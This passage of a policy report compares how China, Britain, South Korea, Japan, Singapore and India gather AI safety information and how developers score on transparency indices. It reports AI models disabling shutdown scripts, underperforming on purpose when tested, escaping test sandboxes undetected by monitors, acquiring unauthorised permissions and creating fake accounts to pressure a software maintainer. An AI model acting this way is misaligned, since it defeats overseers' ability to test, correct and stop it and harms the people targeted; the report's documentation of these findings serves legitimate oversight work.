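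China seems to rely heavily on developers to report those risks themselves. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said that frontier regulation does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

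Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry labels that the public can see, as well as hidden ones in the file's metadata. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes that the accompanying technical standard is mandatory, unlike the one for filing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) judges that China regulates AI output more completely than any other country or bloc it compares. A label can help someone spot a faked video, but it doesn't show whether the model that made the video is dangerous.

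### Severe risks in the national framework

Chinese officials write about severe risks, but mostly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a national guide that is separate from developers' own safety frameworks. The standards committee TC260 writes it under the CAC's guidance, and published the first version in 2024 and the second in 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second version warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but did little more than call for stronger assessment in response.

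TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, warning in its preface that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. The main text describes models that acquire system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do. The framework calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks, and one of its five principles is preventing loss of control. Officials released it in Jinan on 14 September at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

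A box in the framework lists examples. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and others performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test. Some broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real outside systems. The framework attributes these cases to industry reports without naming any company. The last case closely resembles the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had published its technical report on that attack less than three weeks before the framework was published. If that report was the source, Chinese policy had already drawn on an American company's public disclosure without any agreement between the two governments.

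The framework also criticises closed models because the developer alone designs their safety mechanisms, under opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit, though it acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open models. Chinese companies have a commercial interest in this criticism of closed models. They promote open-weight models partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The same criticism applies to the CAC's pre-release tests, which outsiders cannot audit.

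### CAICT's tests and the missing names

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs a separate programme that is closer to Western safety testing. CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. Its first tests that year included attempts to get around models' safeguards.

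In July 2025 CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, focusing on writing code. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. But ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, found that most of CAICT's reported results were anonymous. Only four models received one of the two better ratings, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. The totals do not show which of Alibaba's models these were, or how either of the other two companies' models were rated.

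CAICT summarized these and other tests in a report in November 2025. When testers tried to induce harmful content from one domestic reasoning model, which CAICT did not name, the rate of such content rose by 200%. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1, which it tested with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In 6% of cases, the model's written reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which the testers called a "new type of content security risk".

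Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes what appears to be the same institute's work on coding models and reports that most of them lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. The filing standard does not require this kind of safety information, though a hospital or bank choosing a model would presumably want to know which ones did badly. The institute's accompanying safety report acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because the institute considered it unlikely in the near term. The national framework published the following September seems to express greater concern.

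Anonymity may be necessary to get companies to take part, because the tests are voluntary and a developer that expected to see its name next to "high risk" might stay away. CAICT can still tell each company its results and warn the ministry. But anonymity disadvantages customers, as well as researchers who want to repeat the tests.

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for testing in June and July and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. The programme had five parts, and Ding picked out an example from each:

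- the safety of models that write code
- the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models
- the safety of AI smartphones
- the use of agents to automate security work
- the degree to which AI writes code autonomously

The invitation gave few other details. A certificate would at least link a result to a named company, but if CAICT publicised only the certificates, the public would again not learn which companies had done badly.

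The government may want a more systematic approach. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for AI models. The stated concerns included data leaks and hallucinations, which are less serious risks than biological weapons.

### Is a duty to disclose frontier risks coming?

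None of the Chinese measures described here that were adopted or drafted in 2026 appears to require developers to publish what they know about severe risks. The revised Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but Concordia AI found that the new clause created no legal requirements for companies. A comprehensive AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023 but has not been enacted. Legal experts have drafted their own versions, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in October.

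China has been quicker to adopt binding rules where the harm is closer to daily life. Its rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026 and were looser than the draft. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the draft would have required a human to take over a conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user had thoughts of suicide. The final rules instead require "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

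Rules for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, could come closer to addressing frontier risks. Three agencies, including the CAC, have issued policy opinions on agents, and *Boiling the Frog* (2026) reported in May that a mandatory security standard was in preparation. For lower-risk uses, the opinions favour self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation. A new standards group may also take up severe risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the group's chair, Zhou Bowen, used its first meeting in March to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The vice-chairs come from CAICT and from police and security bodies, so the group's standards might well give the state more information without giving the public more.

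*China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, November 2026), a summary of other outlets' news, described plans for standards that would cover AI from development onwards, but gave no text or timetable. The standards could matter a good deal if they applied to models that companies use in-house, because the Interim Measures don't cover those models.

### Strict about content, hard to check on danger

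The case for the Chinese system is that companies cannot opt out of it. A Chinese developer has to satisfy an official who has used the model and can keep it off the market, whereas a Western developer can weaken its own safety framework, as several have done, and still release a model. The Chinese rule also covers small companies, which California's law mostly exempts. The difference was greater in 2024, before California and the European Union had binding rules of their own, but it still exists.

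The evidence for this strictness mainly concerns content security. Every insider interviewed for Bit Wise expected the officials' tests to focus on political content. The public documents on biological and cyber misuse are largely voluntary guidance and company promises, including the AI Safety Commitments that 17 firms signed in December 2024. Officials may ask harder questions in private during a filing. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

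Companies' compliance is also in doubt. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the filing standard, considers it unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could use forbidden training data and hide it from regulators. If test records were published, rivals, journalists and former employees could challenge false statements in them, though some would still go undetected.

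Outsiders can check the political side fairly easily by talking to the chatbots. China Media Project asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Sample questions linked to the standard treat this subject as a threat to national unity. Two models only described the government's good work, while Alibaba's recommended some programmes but also praised official efforts. A few such questions can show that the training or filtering has had an effect. But finding out whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen takes specialist testers, and if the CAC has employed any, it has not published their results.

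## How do Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India handle safety information?

Outside the United States and China, governments mainly need safety information about foreign products. Britain asks developers for this information, and South Korea requires some of it. Japan, Singapore and India rely mostly on guidance that companies can ignore without risking a fine.

### Britain tests by agreement

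Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. But developers have their own reasons to cooperate. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in which the institute's specialists look for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards and help strengthen them.

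In February 2024, three months after its launch, Britain's AISI set out what it would publish in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It publishes some results but withholds proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It does not declare any model safe, and it leaves developers to decide whether to release a model. In practice, AISI has been more open about its methods than this policy suggests. Its testing software, Inspect, is open source, and institutes in the United States and elsewhere use it.

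AISI has also become more willing to name models. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell which models these were or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. AISI's December 2025 review of two years of testing presented aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In 2026 AISI published findings about named models, including American ones such as Astra and the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not need the developers' agreement to test the two Chinese models, because anyone can download them.

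### A British report on American models

On 2 December 2026 AISI published findings from its tests of unreleased models. Monitors, typically other AI models, read an agent's actions and written reasoning to stop it before it does harm. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the post, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

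AISI named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in its findings. In one test, AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment) while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to break out of the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI had tested scored 32%, but AISI identified it only by the code name DERWENT and did not say who had built it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published these details the next day in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), so Chinese readers could learn about weaknesses in American models from a British government office.

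AISI may have withheld DERWENT's identity because the developer had not yet launched the model. The code name protects a commercial secret while letting the public see the trend. But a customer cannot ask the developer about the result or compare it with the model's system card.

AISI is also open about its own failures. In September the minister for AI told Parliament about the July incident, in which AI agents had acted against real people during one of the institute's cyber tests (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of what Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done, giving readers a rare chance to compare a developer's account with a tester's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. AISI (2026) adds that in the attempted supply-chain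 attack the model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting its code.

### Seventeen days without new models

The British arrangement depends on the American government as well as on the companies. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated reason, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was that officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

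Despite the dispute, AISI published its unflattering finding about Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks four days after the Politico story. But Astra was already on the market. An institute that hopes to get access to a company's next model has some reason to soften its criticism of the current one, and outsiders would struggle to notice if it did.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants AISI to have a legal right of access to AI models instead of relying on companies' goodwill. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on safety claims and mandatory incident reporting.

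In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier AI and warned that rules Britain made alone could restrict its access to foreign technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The government is instead seeking an international agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly offers help in developing standards but says AISI is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

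Reynolds's worry is plausible, since a developer might decide that the British market isn't worth the trouble. The same companies still sell in the European Union despite the duties it has imposed on them, but the European market is much larger. A British law could keep an untested model off the British market, but since it could not make an American company defy the White House, it might not have helped much in September.

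### South Korea's reports go to a ministry

South Korea has chosen to legislate, and its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials described the act's safety duties for frontier models as a world first. They are the first only among national laws, because the European Union and California already had such duties.

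South Korea's safety duties concern models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the American state laws, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Under the draft decree, as the legal publisher Chambers describes it, a model must also meet criteria that the Minister of Science and ICT sets based on the state of the technology and the degree of risk. The ministry planned to finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The ministry can use the criteria to exempt a large model that poses little danger, but not to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing than the threshold.

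A developer whose model qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Foreign developers have the same duties, and large ones with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative to submit the reports. The act does not require developers to publish these reports. They must tell users when a product uses generative AI, but that notice contains no test results.

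South Korea's penalties are mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and a developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, MSIT also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines, but it refused to suspend the duties themselves.

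*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the computing threshold blunt and objects that the act burdens companies with paperwork about process when it should judge performance. The objection seems partly right, because a developer can show the ministry that it followed a sound procedure without revealing much about what the model can do. The ministry might learn more from South Korea's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024. But according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the act assigns the institute to research and analyse risks, which is not the same as a right to inspect each new model.

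### Japan relies on cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, directs companies to cooperate with government policy on AI but contains no fines. If someone uses AI in a way that violates people's rights, the government can study the case and offer guidance or advice. In January 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office asked the social network X to improve its safeguards after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people.

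Requests like this may work better in Japan than elsewhere, because Japanese ministries have long steered industries through informal guidance. Such requests are probably less effective with a foreign developer that has little other business with those ministries.

The act does not list what developers should disclose, but companies can find guidance in the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024. The guidelines ask developers of the most advanced systems to follow an international code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The code calls on developers to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Japan also has an AI safety institute, which publishes guides to testing but cannot require developers to hand over a model.

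### Labels in Singapore, local risks in India

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in May 2024. The framework compares disclosure to the labels on packaged food and suggests that developers give users a standard set of facts:

- the data used in training
- the training infrastructure
- evaluation results
- safety measures
- known risks and limitations
- the intended use
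- the protection of users' data

Only three of the seven items (results, safety measures and risks) are safety information in the sense used here. The framework is voluntary, and the developer chooses how much to write under each item. The framework also suggests that governments may need to know more than the public about models with implications for national security, but it does not set a threshold for identifying those models.

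India briefly tried something much stricter. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommend against a new AI law for now. They call for companies to publish transparency reports on the risk of harm to people and society "in the Indian context", and to share sensitive or proprietary material confidentially with regulators. They also propose a national database of AI incidents. The emphasis on local risks is reasonable, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Tamil, and a developer in California may never have tested it for caste prejudice. But the guidelines do not specify which tests a report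 should include, so two companies could follow them and publish few comparable results.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process also produced the nearest thing to a common disclosure form. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary reporting framework for companies that say they follow the code of conduct. A company fills in a questionnaire, and the OECD posts the answers online. The questionnaire has seven parts:

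- how the company identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and protects its systems
- what it publishes about its advanced models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it funds
- how its work benefits people and society

The questions cover the company's practices, not particular models. A developer can explain that it hires outside experts to attack its models before release without revealing whether the attacks succeeded, so the answers cannot replace a system card. They are more useful for finding out whether a company has a procedure at all, particularly if it publishes little else.

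Twenty organisations answered in the first round, and the OECD published their responses in April 2025. The American ones included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. Seven were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Others came from countries including Canada and Israel, but none came from China. The large Japanese share probably reflects Japan's role in creating the process more than the number of frontier models built there.

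The OECD reviewed these answers in September 2025. It found that large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society. It also found that few organisations apart from some of the largest used technical tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content. It recommended that companies align their terminology and their methods of assessing risk, which suggests that their answers were hard to compare. The review relied on the companies' own descriptions, so it could not establish whether they did what they described.

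### Who must tell whom?

Of the regimes described so far, only the American state laws clearly require developers to publish the results of their assessments of severe risks. US federal policy may be moving towards compulsory reporting. A new presidential task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

| Regime | Who receives unpublished safety information | Must developers report to it? | Must developers publish safety information? |
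|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | State agencies | Yes, on serious incidents; in California and Illinois also on risks from internal use | Yes, safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments (New York from 2027, Illinois in stages from 2027) |
| United States, federal | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | Testing is voluntary; the task force says incident reports are compulsory | No |
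| European Union | AI Office | Yes | Only summaries, under a voluntary code and where necessary to address systemic risks |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, before launch, mainly on content security | Limitations of the service, but no test results |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, for models that meet the computing threshold and the ministry's criteria | No |
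| Britain | AISI | No | No, but AISI publishes selected findings |
| Japan | Ministries and the Cabinet Office | A general duty to cooperate, without fines | No, but guidelines recommend it |
| Singapore | No designated recipient | No | No, but the framework recommends a "food label" |
| India | Relevant regulators | No | No, but guidelines recommend transparency reports |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | None, because the OECD publishes the answers | No | Only if they choose to take part |

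## How much do companies publish, and does nationality explain it?

Most countries' laws require developers to publish little or nothing about the dangers of their models, so how much they publish is largely their own choice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish far more than any Chinese company. But two other American developers, Meta and xAI, are closer to the Chinese companies than to those three, and Mistral, the leading French developer, came last in the most detailed comparison. Nationality seems to explain part of this pattern, more so for test results than for other kinds of disclosure. The evidence comes from very few companies, and the main measure partly reflects how closely they follow Western habits.

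### Nine companies and seven reviewers

That comparison is the AI Safety Index, now in its fourth edition. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff gathered evidence until 3 June from system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews and news reports. They also sent each company a survey about matters companies rarely publish, such as their contracts with outside testers and how they protect whistleblowers.

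Seven experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. The final scores average these grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 points, a D 1.0 and an F 0. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, so two of them could give the same evidence quite different grades.

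| Company | Home country | Overall score | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B+ (3.3) | C+ (2.3) | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | B− (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (headquarters in London) | 2.01 | B− (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | Yes |
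| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D (1.0) | F (0) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D (1.0) | F (0) | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D (1.0) | D− (0.7) | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D− (0.7) | F (0) | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | D− (0.7) | F (0) | No |

The overall score is a poor measure of openness because it also covers matters such as military contracts, corporate structure and performance on safety benchmarks. The grades are also a little old, since reviewers judged OpenAI on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek on V3.2 and had not seen the long system card for Astra or anything DeepSeek published with V4.

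The individual indicators give a better idea of what companies publish. Only Anthropic and xAI release system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before a user types anything. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long specifications of how their models should behave, and OpenAI's is about 28,000 words long. OpenAI has also published nine reports since February 2024 on people who misused its models. All five American companies have a public safety framework, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral have none.

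The Chinese companies do publish some safety information. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also thought it had properly addressed an incident in which a model acted as an agent without permission.

Even the leaders keep some control over which test findings the public sees. OpenAI said in the survey that outside testers need its approval to publish results from before a model's release, and that it has the final say over which of their findings go into its system cards. Google DeepMind reported having the same final say over its own system cards. Four of the American companies also exchange information about threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but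 did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incidents they had discussed.

### Is the gap between countries larger than the gap within one?

The information-sharing grades of the five American companies average 2.2 points (3.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3 and 1.0), and those of the three Chinese companies average 0.9 (1.0, 1.0 and 0.7), a gap of 1.3 points. The difference between the highest and lowest American companies is larger, with Anthropic 2.3 points ahead of xAI. xAI has the same grade as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and Meta and xAI together average 1.15, only a quarter of a point above the Chinese average.

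The gap in information sharing between Chinese and other companies could be a coincidence. There are 84 ways to pick three companies out of nine, and in ten of them the three companies average 0.9 points or less. Labelling three companies "Chinese" at random would therefore produce an average at least as low as the real one about 12% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since the Institute did not choose its companies at random.

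Nationality looks more important in the risk-assessment grades. None of the ten information-sharing indicators directly covers whether a company has published the results of its dangerous capability evaluations. The Institute considers those tests under risk assessment, where reviewers judge a company's testing mostly from what the company has published. In that domain the American companies average 1.8 points and all three Chinese companies have an F. That 1.8-point gap is slightly larger than the 1.6-point spread among the American companies. Even xAI, whose assessments had "gaping holes" according to one reviewer, did better than Z.ai. If three companies were picked at random, the chance that all three had an F would be only about 5% (four of the 84 possible combinations).

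This agrees with the very low count of published Chinese test results that China Economic Review reported. But Mistral also got an F, so the divide in this small sample is between the American companies and all the others, rather than between the Chinese companies and the rest.

The pattern is also recent. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai 1.50 points for risk assessment, ahead of Meta and xAI at 1.18. Reviewers had praised Z.ai as the only company that let outside testers publish their findings without censorship. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai said it had not commissioned any independent tests of its current model for dangerous capabilities before release. It may have lost marks partly for being candid. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer, which gave the reviewers less to criticise, but they received the same F as Z.ai.

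### How Western is the yardstick?

Five of the ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company has joined something:

- the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework
- the European Union's code of practice
- the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul
- the Institute's own survey
- an open letter of October 2025, issued by the Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely

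A company can do well on most of these indicators without revealing what any of its models can do. The Hiroshima framework is an awkward test for Chinese companies in particular, and the evidence sheets for all three include the note "not based in G7 nation". Two more indicators concern what companies' leaders say about extreme risks and how companies lobby on AI laws. Reviewers criticised Google for its uncooperative stance on regulation and Mistral for playing down the dangers of advanced AI. Those criticisms may be fair, but both companies could have addressed them without publishing any more safety information.

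The bias seems to be real, but it does not explain everything. Mistral signed both the European code and the Seoul commitments and still got a D−. Meta declined to sign the code and did not answer the Hiroshima questionnaire, but it got a slightly better grade than Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments and answered the survey. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed the open letter, while nobody in the leadership of the other eight companies did.

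In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute called its own method of scoring companies "rather Western-centric". It scored them on self-governance and information sharing, norms it described as "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It added that Chinese companies had less reason to regulate themselves because China already had rules for generative AI, and that language barriers might have affected its reading of Chinese documents.

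The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this in the December 2025 edition. It gave reviewers a briefing on Chinese law, from binding statutes to draft standards, so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American assumptions, and Yi Zeng joined the panel. But the same edition also added three of the five indicators about joining initiatives, covering the European code, the Seoul commitments and the open letter. These changes may have pushed the Chinese grades in opposite directions. The July 2026 edition kept both the briefing and the new indicators.

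| Edition | Chinese companies in the comparison | American average for information sharing | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| December 2025 | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| July 2026 | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The gap shrank by two thirds in five months and then almost doubled. DeepSeek's grade went from F to C− and then to D−. It seems unlikely that the company's habits changed so much in a year. The panel, the indicators and the briefing all changed, which may explain more of the movement than anything the companies did. Meta had the lowest information-sharing grade in December 2025, below all three Chinese companies, but was above them again by July.

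A drawback of the briefing is that reviewers could give DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud credit for being subject to an incident-reporting law but had no way to tell whether they obeyed it. The three companies' July 2026 evidence sheets contain the same description of the Chinese rules and nothing about what any of them has reported.

### A second index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, uses a different method. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators and includes DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. The index covers much more than safety, including companies' training data and the environmental effects of their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

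The lowest scores reported there also count against a simple national explanation. xAI and Midjourney, an American company that makes image generators, each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a summary by the index's authors, reports that the two companies share no information about their training data, their models' risks or their steps to reduce those risks. It concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. The authors were contrasting company choice with industry-wide incentives and did not test nationality directly, but a strong national effect would fit poorly with their conclusion.

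Companies also differed in how much they helped the researchers. Seven, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted a transparency report on their main model. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the Stanford team had to write the reports for the other six. Those six include DeepSeek and Alibaba, but also Mistral, xAI, Midjourney and Anthropic. Anthropic had the best information-sharing grade in all three editions of the AI Safety Index discussed above, so a company's willingness to fill in a particular form is weak evidence of how open it is.

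### Culture, or duties to the state?

The evidence fits only loosely with Chinese corporate culture being the main reason for the gap. If it were, Chinese companies should resemble one another, change slowly and be reticent about most things. Z.ai has answered the Institute's survey in each of the last three editions, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not answered any that they received in that period. All three release the weights of many of their models, which would be strange for generally secretive companies. Chinese corporate culture also cannot explain the low grades of xAI and Mistral. The Future of Life Institute gave no source for its remark about Chinese corporate culture, and the reasoning risks being circular if the main evidence for a secretive culture is that the companies publish little.

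China's regulations offer a more specific explanation. A company that has passed the filing procedure can point to its registration and may feel little need to reassure the public. American developers have no federal licence to show, so they have more reason to win trust by publishing. If this explanation is right, Chinese companies would tell the state things they do not tell the public.

Some of Z.ai's answers fit that prediction. It said in the 2026 survey that it had set up a 24-hour line to government agencies for specific dangers, such as biological or cyber risks. The Future of Life Institute also reported in December 2025 that Z.ai had committed to informing regulators if tests showed a model posed an unacceptable risk. OpenAI, which publishes much more, said in the 2026 survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body in that situation. A few months later,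 it nevertheless publicly announced its finding about Astra.

The explanation works less well for the most severe risks. The filing procedure mostly concerns content security, and the Future of Life Institute told its reviewers in 2026 that no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addressed frontier risks. A developer's report to officials is therefore not a substitute for a public report on these risks, unless officials informally ask questions such as whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

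EU law requires Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to give the AI Office confidential reports on their models, and they still publish more than the other companies. Mistral is subject to the same law and publishes little. A duty to report privately does not seem to stop companies from publishing, at least when they already do so. It might still keep others from starting, which would be consistent with both the Chinese and the American evidence.

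### Money, customers and open weights

Testing a model for severe risks takes specialists, computing power and time. Z.ai said in its survey response that its Safety Center had more than ten technical staff, who worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI listed eight safety research teams and projects, including one for dangerous capability evaluations. If resources determined how much companies publish, rich companies everywhere would publish more than poor ones. Mistral and DeepSeek fit this pattern fairly well. Alibaba Cloud does not, because it belongs to one of China's largest technology companies and scored almost exactly the same as Z.ai. Meta and xAI are also rich companies that don't fit the pattern.

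Some disclosures also take almost no effort. A company can publish its system prompt by copying a text file to a website, but seven of the nine companies have not done so.

A shortage of staff may explain why a company hasn't run safety tests better than it explains why a company withholds results. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. An F in risk assessment could mean that Alibaba Cloud never tested whether Qwen3.5 could help with biological weapons, or that it ran the tests and didn't disclose the results. Not testing would be a worse sign for safety, while withholding results would be a worse sign for openness. A company that has results can publish them, but one that has none first needs the people and money to run tests.

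Companies may publish little because few customers ask for safety information, but neither index measures customer demand. If demand matters, companies whose customers ask for more should publish more. Two American cases suggest that some kinds of outside pressure do work. xAI released its system prompts after two embarrassing incidents in 2025 in which someone changed the prompt without authorisation and the chatbot censored political content or made racially charged statements. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed its restrictive agreements with departing staff.

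The pressure in both cases appears to have come more from the press and the public than from paying customers. Chinese companies may face less of this pressure over safety, but the indexes contain no evidence about what Chinese customers want. A buyer who sees a filing number may reasonably assume that someone has checked the product. Weak demand is not unique to China either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford scores, describes developers that lack incentives to be highly transparent.

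The release of open weights fits the grades better than most of the other explanations. The four companies without a safety framework, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, are all prominent developers of open-weight models. They might feel that they are already open enough, since anyone can download and test their models. This would explain why Mistral resembles the Chinese companies, which Chinese culture and law cannot explain. It would not explain xAI's low grades as easily.

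This is a weak justification, though, because a company can release both the weights and its own test results. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks, to estimate the worst someone else could do with the weights, and published a paper on the results. Such testing is arguably more important for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot recall an open model.

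### Politics and sanctions

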